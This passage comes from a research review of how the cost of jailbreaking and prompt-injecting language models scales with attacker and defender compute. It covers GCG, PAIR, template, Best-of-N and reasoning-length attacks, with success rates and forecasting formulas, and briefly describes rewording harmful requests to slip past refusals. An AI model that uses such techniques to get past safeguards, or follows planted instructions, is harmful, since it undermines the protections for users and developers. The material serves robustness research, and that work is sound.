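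The main weakness is the original training schedule. Smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly. Canale points out that this probably inflated the smaller models' costs and so made the exponent look lower than it is. The four smallest sizes all followed the same schedule, but the exponent for these alone is 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the schedule lowered the overall estimate.

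### Two exponents that answer different questions

The exponent of 0.60 describes what happens when the model grows and the attack keeps the same number of steps. It doesn't contradict an m above 1, which describes what happens when the attack grows and the model stays the same size.

They are easy to confuse because an attack on a larger model also takes more FLOPs. In Canale's analysis, the compute for a fixed 128 steps rises in proportion to N because each step takes more compute on a larger model. Substituting the attacker's compute A for N would make defence compute proportional to A^0.60, as if m were below 1. But m measures a different increase, in which an attacker with ten times the compute can take ten times as many steps against the same model.

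Defence can take a smaller share of pretraining compute as models grow, but a larger share as attackers' budgets grow, and both effects can operate at once. Suppose that the compute needed for defence grows as N^0.60 · t^m, where N is model size, t is the number of attack steps, and m = 1.25, which corresponds to the illustrative slope of 0.8. If the model becomes ten times larger and t stays the same, defence's share of pretraining compute falls to 40% of what it was. If attackers also take about twice as many steps, the share returns to its original level, and if they take more steps than that, it rises above it.

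### Whether larger models could favour the defender

Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage at every model size studied, but that defenders might gain it at much larger sizes. On the plot of the 2% curves, larger models lie further up and to the left, which means that when defenders use the same share of pretraining compute, attackers need a larger share to succeed against a larger model. If this shift continues, an attack must eventually take more compute than the defence, even with slopes below 1.

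Dividing both budgets by the same pretraining compute leaves their ratio unchanged, so the units alone don't explain the shift. Canale's exponent gives a rough estimate of how fast the ratio changes with model size N. The compute for a fixed number of attack steps grows as N, and the compute needed to defend against them grows as N^0.60. The ratio of attack compute to defence compute therefore grows as N^0.40, which is a factor of about 2.5 in the defender's favour for every tenfold increase in model size.

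At 2.6 billion parameters, the defence used about 0.03% of pretraining compute. A 128-step attack on one email used on the order of a millionth of pretraining compute, so the defence used roughly a hundred times as much as the attack. Closing a hundredfold gap at this rate would take five tenfold increases in model size, to about 260 trillion parameters, or about 7 trillion at the end of Canale's interval most favourable to the defender. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but even the lower one is more than 2,000 times the size of the largest model in Canale's data, which cover a 340-fold range of model sizes.

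The trend may also weaken. Canale found signs that the exponent rises with model size, which would slow the shift, though the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The uneven training schedule probably makes the shift look faster than it is. Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training preserved large models' initial advantage but did not increase it. On tasks where large models start with no advantage, there may be less of a shift to extrapolate.

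The point at which attacking takes more compute than defending also depends on the number of targets. An attacker who optimises a separate string for each of a hundred emails uses about as much compute as the defender of the 2.6-billion-parameter model, while an attacker who needs one success uses a hundredth of that. The first case may be realistic for a spam filter, but one success may be enough against a model that could help build a weapon. Gleave adds that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit.

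### From classifiers to chatbots

Howe and colleagues chose classifiers because success is unambiguous and even very small models can do the tasks. The results also have direct practical relevance, because companies use classifiers to filter what chatbots receive and produce. But the team did not apply adversarial training to the chat models in the refusal task, so those experiments show how attack success changes as models grow, but not how the defender's budget scales with the attacker's. A chatbot has to refuse many kinds of request while remaining useful, and both requirements could change how much compute it takes to defend.

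The classifiers' final layer, like a probe, turns activations into a score. But adversarial training adjusted the whole model beneath that layer, whereas a developer who adds a probe normally leaves the model unchanged. Training a probe takes far less compute, so the defender's curve would start much lower on the compute axis. But a probe can only use the information already present in the activations, so more training may stop helping sooner. The Pythia curves don't show which of these effects matters more.

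Other defences could have different exponents. Howe and colleagues briefly examined a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, since strings of odd tokens should stand out. BEAST raised the peak perplexity in only two of 21 sampled texts. Ordinary texts also varied so much in perplexity that any threshold would have missed many attacks or blocked many harmless messages. Howe and colleagues suggest combining such a filter with other defences and measuring the combination in the same way, by varying both the attacker's and the defender's budgets.

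## How model size, safety training and reasoning time change the cost of an attack

Howe and colleagues varied both the attacker's and the defender's budgets, but only for classifiers and one kind of training. Chatbot developers can also try to make attacks take more effort by using a larger model, adding safety training, or letting the model reason longer before it answers. Most experiments on these measures compare a few finished models and don't gradually increase the defender's budget. They still show that the effect depends heavily on the attack and on the unit used to measure the attacker's effort.

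### One scale for different attacks

To put different attacks on one scale, Ehghaghi and colleagues count about 2·N·L FLOPs for running a model with N parameters over L tokens, and about twice that for computing gradients. They report totals in teraFLOPs (TFLOPs), each a trillion FLOPs. They tested three attacks:

- JailBroken disguises the request with a template chosen at random from eight, such as a role-play or an encoded version of the text. Each query takes one reply from the target and one reading by a judge, a model with 8 billion parameters that decides whether the attack worked.
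- PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack from the tests on Beam, adds the cost of an attacker model with 7 billion parameters.
- GCG, the gradient attack from the classifier experiments, adds 20 tokens to the request. Because it tests 128 candidate strings at each step, it takes far more computation than a template.

Their main measure is compute to 50% risk. They ran each attack on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, with limits of up to ten queries per request. They found the lowest limit at which the attack had succeeded on at least half of the requests, and averaged the computation spent per request up to that limit. An attack stops once it succeeds on a request, so early successes add less to the average.

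| Model | GCG (TFLOPs) | PAIR (TFLOPs) | JailBroken (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, supervised stage | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, preference stage | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, final stage | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
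| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Templates needed the least compute to reach 50% on every model in the table, but their figures leave out the work of inventing them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) gives the extreme case of an attack that uses zero FLOPs because it only looks up finished jailbreaks. The paper also argues that such attacks quickly lose their value, because developers are likely to patch known templates in newer models.

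### Model size and the price of a query

The cost of GCG rises 20-fold from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, while that of JailBroken rises only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against gradient attacks and poorly against templates. But each query to a larger model takes more compute, even if the attack succeeds after the same number of queries. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the extra compute per GCG step could explain most of the 20-fold rise.

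The compute formulas give a rough estimate of how many more queries the attacks needed on the larger model. If attacks on the smallest model typically succeeded after about one query, a template query takes about 8 TFLOPs, nearly all of it for the judge, since the small model's reply takes only about 0.25. A reply from the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5, so 22.8 TFLOPs are enough for about two queries, including the judge. For GCG, testing the candidates takes about 13 TFLOPs per step on the small model and 180 on the large one. With the judge included, the reported totals correspond to about one step on the small model and two on the large one.

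By this estimate, both attacks needed about twice as many queries on the larger model, and most of the gap between 20-fold and 2.8-fold comes from the compute used per query. The estimate is uncertain because the published figures are not fully consistent. At the text lengths the paper gives for the judge, one reading would take about 30 TFLOPs, more than the total for a template attack on the smallest model. The results after ten queries still suggest that size gave more protection against GCG, whose success rate fell from 99% to 73%, than against JailBroken, whose success rate fell from 99% to 94%.

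A larger model also requires more computation from the defender on every request. If we count that 15-fold increase as defence cost, the slopes are about 1.1 for GCG and 0.4 for templates, which correspond to defence-cost exponents of about 0.9 and 2.6. The GCG figure looks good for the defender mainly because the attacker has to run the same large model. Counting all the extra computation as defence is also debatable, since developers choose larger models mainly for their abilities.

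An attacker can avoid much of this computation by optimising the string on a small model and then sending it to a large one. Strings that GCG optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, and on 6% in a second test collection, JailbreakBench. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so this method needs little compute, but its success rate stayed well below 50%.

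### Safety training that protects unevenly

The four Tulu 3 models all have 8 billion parameters, so a query costs about the same for each, and differences in attack cost come mostly from the number of queries. Developers train Tulu 3 first to imitate good example replies, then on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check.

The model was hardest to attack after the supervised stage. Within ten queries, GCG succeeded on 31% of requests and PAIR on 42%. After the preference stage, PAIR succeeded on 75%. After the final stage, templates succeeded on 90%, and the computation they needed to reach 50% was 25.7 TFLOPs, down from 52.4 after the supervised stage. Templates had only just reached 50% at the supervised stage, so if their success rate had been slightly lower, the result would have been "not reached" instead of 52.4.

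Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference stage overfits to data with few attacks, and that rewards for correct answers can weaken careful refusals, but they did not test these explanations. Total training computation rose from stage to stage while the cost of an attack fell, so a developer's total is a poor measure of how much computation it has used for defence.

Safety training also had mixed effects. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety, raised the compute PAIR needed from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs and cut its success rate after ten queries from 98% to 75%. But GCG, which never reached 50% success on the original model, reached it on the SafeRL version at 189 TFLOPs. This is probably because the safety training used attacks written in natural language, while GCG produces odd strings unlike anything in that training.

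An attacker who can choose will use the method that needs the least computation. For Qwen3-4B that was a template both before and after the safety training, and the computation it needed rose only from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, about 16%. On the safer model, template attacks needed about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. Results on JailbreakBench were similar, although it shares some requests with HarmBench. None of the three attacks adapts to a particular defence, so the most efficient real attack may need less computation than the table shows.

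### Ceilings and rates

Compute to 50% risk picks out one point on a curve. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted the whole curve for four kinds of attack on several model families. They used a saturating exponential, which in its usual form is:

S = S_max · (1 − e^(−k·A))

Here A is the attacker's computation and S is the attack's success. The ceiling S_max is the level that success approaches as computation grows, and the rate k determines how quickly it gets there. Solving for the computation needed to reach a target τ gives:

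A = (1/k) · ln(S_max / (S_max − τ))

A defence can lower either k or the ceiling. Halving k doubles the computation the attacker needs to reach any target. Lowering the ceiling increases that computation only slightly at first, but sharply as the ceiling nears the target. For a target of 50%, for example, the attacker needs 0.8/k with a ceiling of 90% and 2.4/k with a ceiling of 55%. If the ceiling is 50% or lower, the attacker can't reach the target with any amount of computation.

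The log-odds formula that fitted the classifier experiments has no ceiling below 100%, so the two formulas give very different predictions for large budgets. A fitted ceiling also applies only to one attack method on one model, so a different attack may exceed it, as the agent did after PAIR plateaued on Beam.

Wang and colleagues found that attacks that rewrite prompts tend to use computation more efficiently than those that optimise strings. When both started from the same state, the rewriting attacks made better progress. Misinformation was typically easier to obtain than other harmful content. These findings agree with the Qwen and Tulu experiments, where the gradient attack always used the most computation and results differed widely between subjects.

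### Counting calls to the target

FLOPs are a poor measure of effort for someone attacking a hosted model, because the attacker doesn't run the model and usually can't know its size. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target model instead, for three reasons. Every attack through a chat interface has to call the target, whereas only some use gradients or a second model. Calls are scarce, because providers limit how many a user can make and may suspend suspicious accounts. Finally, anyone can count calls exactly but can only guess a closed model's FLOPs. Each call also gives a defence that monitors requests another chance to catch the attacker.

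In a comparison of 11 attacks with up to 100 calls per request, the ranking depended on the call limit. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, TAP, which uses an attacker model to explore many rewrites, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls. Best-of-N, which tries random variations of the prompt, succeeded on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had overtaken TAP, with 96.0% against 91.5% for TAP.

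Counting calls also removes the price effect that complicates the comparison of model sizes. The table shows the average number of calls per request, with each failure counted as 100 calls.

| Target model | Best-of-N | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 27.4 | 16.2 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 23.0 | 10.9 | 32.8 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 37.2 | 61.2 | 69.5 |
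| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 60.9 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

The larger Llama model was no harder to break overall, and two of the three attacks needed fewer calls against it. In the gpt-oss family, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models, all three attacks needed more calls against the larger model. Size alone therefore doesn't reliably increase the number of calls an attack needs, which fits the uneven results for classifiers before adversarial training.

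Counting only calls to the target misses the work an attacker does between them. The attack ReNeLLM succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average with only 3.9 calls to the target, but it may rewrite a prompt many times before sending it. For this reason, He and colleagues count calls to the attacker's own model separately. They found that no existing attack driven by a language model was efficient by both measures. They then built one that did better, succeeding on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls, with about seven calls to the attacker's model per request.

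*TRACE* (2026) uses a third measure, the average budget per request divided by the success rate. If an attack spends 10 queries per request and succeeds on 25% of them, each success takes 40 queries. Dividing the defended model's figure by the undefended model's shows how many times more budget an attacker needs per success. The measure suits an attacker who wants many successes and doesn't care which requests produce them. It can't replace the curve between the two budgets, because two defences with the same budget per success may allow very different success rates.

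### More capable attackers

None of these units measures the quality of the attacker's own model. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) studied more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, using attacks that imitate how people write jailbreaks. More capable models were better attackers, but their success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

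A revised version of *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs and fits an S-shaped curve relating attack success to the capability gap between the two models. With the median fitted values, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. Some early Llama models didn't follow the general pattern.

A wide gap between attacker and target may therefore make a large target look sturdier than it is. Ehghaghi et al. and He et al. both used a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and He et al. ran it against targets of up to 120 billion parameters, so some of the extra calls needed against gpt-oss could reflect a weak attacker. The gap also changes as better models become available to download, because attackers can then use the same number of calls, without spending more, to achieve more against a system that stays in service.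 People's ability to write jailbreaks improves much more slowly, so according to the curve, unaided human testers will find newer models increasingly hard to break.

### Reasoning as a defence paid for on every request

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A developer can let them write more, which uses more computation on every request, including harmless ones. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether longer reasoning makes attacks harder. The tests used o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, with no adversarial training against the attacks in the study.

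The main tests used maths problems, because a wrong answer is easy to recognise. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker controlled the text between them. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In one attack, the attacker filled the space with examples of the desired wrong answer, and the budget was the number of tokens. In another, a language model wrote the text and revised it after each failure, for up to 25 attempts.

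Zaremba and colleagues varied both the attacker's budget and the model's reasoning time. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used more tokens or attempts, but for any fixed attacker budget, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The pattern was similar when the model read web pages where the attacker had planted instructions. With enough reasoning, the success rate fell to zero in most of these settings.

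This design is one of the few that could be used to estimate the defence-cost exponent, m. On a grid of attacker budget against reasoning, with both on logarithmic scales, m is the slope of a contour of equal attack success. The paper presents such grids as heat maps without fitting the contours. Its results therefore show that more reasoning can offset a larger attack on these tasks, but not whether reasoning has to grow faster than the attack.

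Results with human attackers were less regular. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at another level succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Each average rests on only 20 successful prompts, so the small differences mean little. The attempts needed about doubled from the lowest level to the highest, which is real protection, but the attackers' success rate stayed far from zero.

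Longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, so only part of its compute counts as a defence cost. A developer can also vary the amount of reasoning by request and save the longest reasoning for high-stakes cases. Adversarial training can't be adjusted this way because its compute is spent in advance.

### Where longer reasoning fails

Ordinary harmful requests were the clearest exception in the o1 experiments. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing the harmful purpose from the wording. For example, a request for help with plagiarism can become a question about how people got away with it in the past. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules, because the automated grader counted answers as harmful that may not have violated the model's policy. Reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it can't settle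 whether a request is allowed when the rule is ambiguous. This limits its value against misuse, where the line between general information and real help is often hard to draw.

An attacker can also get a model to reason less. One prompt in the study did this, making o1-mini much easier to attack and o1-preview somewhat easier. A monitor could look for unusually short reasoning, but very long reasoning can also be a bad sign. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

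An attacker who has the model's parameters can mount a stronger attack by setting the input embeddings directly. With enough unrestricted embeddings, the attack succeeded almost every time. The optimised embeddings were sometimes more than 1,000 times larger than normal ones. Limiting them to normal size generally made longer reasoning useful as a defence again.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same question in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, using 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They forced the models to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success at keeping a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. But refusals of harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate, for instance, stayed at around 70%. The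 protection against planted instructions also took a lot of computation, and even with 160 times as much reasoning, QwQ-32B failed to ignore about a quarter of them.

If the attacker can read the reasoning, longer reasoning can do harm. Suppose each token has a small chance p of revealing something the model should withhold. The chance of at least one leak in L tokens is then 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p = 0.0001, it is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning alone, the resistance of one 14-billion-parameter model to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. The final answers may not have been equally bad, because a model can mention a planted instruction without following it. But if the reasoning mentions a secret or dangerous information, that may be all the attacker needs.

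Newer experiments also find smaller and less regular gains from extra reasoning. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on harmful requests split into pieces that the model had to put together. In one setting, it responded safely to 72% at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. In another, the figures were 7%, 60% and 76%. Most of the improvement in both settings came from raising the effort from low to medium. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), an automated attack on GPT-5 succeeded on 14% of requests with minimal reasoning, 23% with low and none with medium.

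### Reasoning helps robust models more

Images were another exception for OpenAI's reasoning models. On photographs that earlier researchers had altered to fool other chatbots, an o1 model with vision answered wrongly 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested. McDonald and colleagues propose an explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which is that extra computation at the time of use helps more when the model's training data resemble the components of the attacked input. A model that misreads the picture has nothing reliable to reason about. In one of their examples, an ordinary model described an altered photograph of a bird as a person swimming, and a second model that reasoned from this description couldn't recover the right answer.

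They tested the hypothesis on three related models with low, medium and high robustness from training. The attacker used gradients to alter a picture until the model misnamed the colour, shape or texture of an object. The defence was a sentence in the prompt that described the object correctly, and an instruction to trust the text over the picture. They repeated the sentence to add computation. The table gives the average number of attack steps needed when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 64 out of 255.

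| Robustness from training | No sentence | One sentence | Five repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Medium | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| High | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The same five repetitions made the attack about 1.2 times as long on the least robust model and 2.5 times as long on the most robust one. Most of that gain came from the first copy of the sentence, and the other four increased the attacker's steps by only about a quarter. When the attacker could change colour values by at most 16, the medium model also benefited, and the attack lengthened from 18.8 to 27.2 steps. This fits the hypothesis, because smaller changes keep the picture closer to those the model saw in training.

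Model size did not substitute for this training. Asking the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-VL to reason before answering raised its accuracy on the altered photographs from 13% to 18%, which wasn't statistically significant at the study's threshold. The same instruction raised the accuracy of the much smaller, highly robust model from 62% to 73%. The two models' accuracies aren't directly comparable because the large model chose from 1,000 labels and the small one from 30, but the gains are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

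However, more adversarial training doesn't always make longer reasoning more useful. When McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the image-reading part of a reasoning model, some versions that put more weight on resisting attacks gained less from longer reasoning. They suspect that training had already provided most of the available benefit. Those versions were also less accurate on unaltered pictures, so they would make more mistakes on harmless requests.

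## Repeated attempts: how success grows with the number of tries

The simplest way for an attacker to use a larger budget is to try more times. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a request that has failed many times may still succeed, especially if the attacker varies the wording. For this kind of attack, a short calculation gives the chance of success after a given number of tries, and how much a defence must improve to keep up with a more persistent attacker.

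### A single request

Suppose every try succeeds with the same chance p, whatever happened on earlier tries. The chance S of at least one success in N tries then has the same form as the chance of a leak in long reasoning:

S = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The number of tries needed to reach a given S is therefore about:

N = ln(1 / (1 − S)) / p

For a 50% chance of success, the numerator is ln 2, so the attacker needs about 0.69/p tries. The table gives this number for three values of p.

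| Chance per try | 2% chance of success | 50% chance of success | 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 69 | 298 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 693 | 2,994 |
| 0.01% | 202 | 6,931 | 29,956 |

Dividing p, the chance that a single try succeeds, by k multiplies the number of tries needed by k, whatever overall success rate the attacker wants. If a filter catches nine out of ten tries that would otherwise have worked, the attacker needs ten times as many tries but still succeeds eventually.

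The formula also implies that a short test cannot rule out a small p. If 200 tries at a request all fail, p may still be as high as 1.5%, because at that rate all 200 would fail about 5% of the time. An attacker would then have even odds of at least one success within 46 tries.

### Why averages behave differently

Published attack success rates are averages over many requests, and some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose half the requests in a test have a 10% chance of success on each try and the other half have a 0.01% chance. About 5% of first tries succeed. After 100 tries, almost all the easy requests have succeeded but only 1% of the hard ones, so the average is about 50%. After 10,000 tries it is still only 82%. If every request had a 5% chance on each try, more than 99% would succeed within 100 tries.

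Real systems show the same slowdown. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the model's input. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had a 4.7% chance per try, the rates would be 38% after ten tries and 99% after 100.

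The news site VentureBeat reports that when a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first try and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded by the 200th try. To calculate how many extra tries the safeguards force an attacker to make, we would need to know how many tries it took to reach 57.1% without them. Developers rarely publish success rates at enough different numbers of tries to work this out. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers and found that only Anthropic reported prompt injection success at more than one number of tries.

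*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the shape of these averages depends on how many requests have a very small p. After N tries, the requests that remain unbroken are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, the unbroken share falls as N^(−b), which is a power law. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, an average that follows this power law must come from a distribution of p that has this x^b form near zero.

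When the exponent b is 1, an attacker needs twice as many tries to halve the unbroken share. When b is 0.3, it takes about ten times as many, because more of the remaining requests are extremely hard.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on jailbreak data for 159 harmful requests. Each request followed the formula for a single p, while the average over requests followed a power law for most models. On Llama 3 8B, however, the attack's average success rate rose faster than any power law. The attack had succeeded on every request within the allowed number of tries, so the data contained no extremely hard requests to slow that rise.

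### Ten thousand random variations

Those data came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which started this line of work. Its attack, Best-of-N, is the random-variation method in He and colleagues' comparison. The attack doesn't learn from failures, so the tries are close to independent. An automated judge screened the replies, and the researchers checked every flagged reply by hand.

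When each request was sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, without variation, 0.6% succeeded. The success rate rose to 41% with up to 100 variations per request and 78% with up to 10,000. Against GPT-4o, the rate was 50% after 100 tries, which cost $9, and 89% after 10,000. Against Gemini 1.5 Pro, it rose from 0% for a single plain request to 50% after 10,000 variations. The method also worked on images and speech.

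With ASR for the attack success rate, the results for most models lay close to this curve:

−ln(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

When ASR is near 100%, −ln(ASR) nearly equals the unbroken share, so this is the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues later explained. The exponent b was similar for many of the models, but a varied widely.

The two Claude figures for 100 and 10,000 tries imply that b is about 0.28. If the curve continued, raising the success rate from 78% to 90% would take about 22 times as many tries, compared with only 1.5 times as many if all requests had the same p. The number of tries needed therefore rises steeply for an attacker who wants answers to nearly all of a set of requests, but not for one who would accept an answer to any of the easier ones.

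Hughes and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the final success rate, after 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

The study tested one defence on model internals, circuit breakers. After 10,000 tries, attacks had succeeded on 52% of requests against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, compared with 94% against Llama 3.1 8B without them. When requests were ranked by difficulty for the attacker, the rank correlations were 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models, but only 0.3 to 0.5 between the model with circuit breakers and the others. The defence therefore seems to protect some requests much more than others, rather than dividing every p by the same factor. The study tested only one version of the defence,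 so its results can't be used to estimate a defence-cost exponent.

The number of tries measures effort only for a particular attack. When Hughes and colleagues combined random variation with another jailbreak technique, the tries needed to break 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274. Successful text variations worked only about 30% of the time when the researchers sent them again.

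### Forecasts from a small test

Running ten thousand tries per request takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to predict success rates at large budgets from small tests. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why fitting a straight line to the logarithms, as Hughes and colleagues did, can give poor forecasts. The success rates at different N come from the same tries, so they aren't independent, and they also differ in precision. The line may also fit only the early part of a curve whose slope later changes.

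Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how p varies between requests. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes depending on two parameters, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed number of successes for each request most likely. They also give more tries to the requests that have been hardest so far, because these determine success at large N.

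Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same distribution to jailbreaks in a method called SABER. With Beta-distributed chances, the unbroken share at large N is:

1 − ASR = C · N^(−α)

Here C depends on α and β. Feng and colleagues forecast the unbroken share after N tries by multiplying the share measured after n tries by (n/N)^α. If 30% of requests remain unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 30% × 0.1^0.4, or about 12%. A small α means that attack success grows slowly with more tries. Their commentary reverses this relationship at one point, but the error doesn't affect their formula or forecasts.

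SABER was tested on 159 requests with three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. Using 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success per try, was off by 12.04 points. This method treats any request with no success in 100 tries as impossible to break, even though its true chance may be 0.5% per try.

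As in He and colleagues' comparison, the ranking of attacks depended on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that generates adversarial endings for the request did better than random variation on the first try. Random variation was ahead by the 15th try, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other attack.

### Whether the exponent stays constant

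Under a power law, every tenfold increase in tries reduces the unbroken share by the same factor. Two studies from 2026 challenge this pattern in different ways.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain requests with requests to which they had added a string optimised to break the model. They call this prompt injection, although the string comes from the person making the request. For plain requests, the unbroken share followed a power law. With the added string, it fell faster:

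1 − ASR = C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests have a chance of success per try arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If the added string gives every request at least some minimum chance, that minimum determines μ, and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With a minimum of 0.1% per try, this factor alone divides the share of unbroken requests by about 22,000 after 10,000 tries.

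Halder and colleagues saw this faster decline in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. A stronger model, which they list as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack. They conclude that the outcome depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. On this account, if a defence fails to keep the chance of success per attempt close to zero for the hardest requests, attackers will succeed on all of them within a fairly narrow range of budgets.

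Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the constant exponent and this explanation of the exponential decline. In Biroli's model, borrowed from the physics of particles that escape from a trap, each request has a fixed barrier and each random variation adds a further barrier of random height. At the standard sampling setting, the chance that a reply is harmful is:

p = e^(−(fixed barrier + added barrier))

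Barriers are measured on a natural-log scale, so raising the total barrier by 2.3 makes a success ten times rarer. Five numbers describe a set of requests: the average fixed barrier, its spread, how strongly requests respond to variation, how much that response differs between requests, and the correlation between the fixed barrier and the response.

This model contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent rises with the number of tries and the unbroken share falls more and more steeply on a logarithmic plot. Biroli fitted the five numbers to 400 harmful requests with up to 100 variations each, then ran a separate test with 10,000 variations. The table shows the exponent at different points on the curve for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, based on the stricter of two automated judges.

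| Tries per request | Measured exponent | Barrier model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Halving the unbroken share would take about 200 times as many tries at an exponent of 0.13, but about three times as many at 0.65. A forecast that assumes a constant exponent is therefore too optimistic for the defender, and the error grows with the attacker's budget. Earlier results fit this pattern. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models that proved easiest to break, and nine of SABER's 12 forecasts for 1,000 tries were also too low, mostly by only a few points.

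Between 100 and 10,000 tries, the barrier model's predictions of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, using the more lenient judge. Feng and colleagues' Beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. However, Biroli generated 300 replies to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, which is three times as many as in the test with 10,000 tries. The experiment is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a developer could forecast as accurately from 100 replies.

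### What a finite set of requests can show

Biroli also saw an exponential decline, but attributes it to the test having a finite number of requests. Any finite set has a hardest request. Once N is well above 1/p for that request, it accounts for nearly all remaining failures, and the average follows the exponential formula for a single request. When Biroli repeated the calculation with random subsets of the 400 requests, the decline began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

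The cause of Halder and colleagues' results is still unclear. An optimised string may raise every request's chance of success above some minimum, as they propose. But it would also make the hardest request in the test easier, so the effect of a finite set would appear sooner. Repeating their attack on larger sets of requests would help distinguish the two explanations. If the string creates a real minimum, the exponential decline should begin after about the same number of tries, however many requests the set contains.

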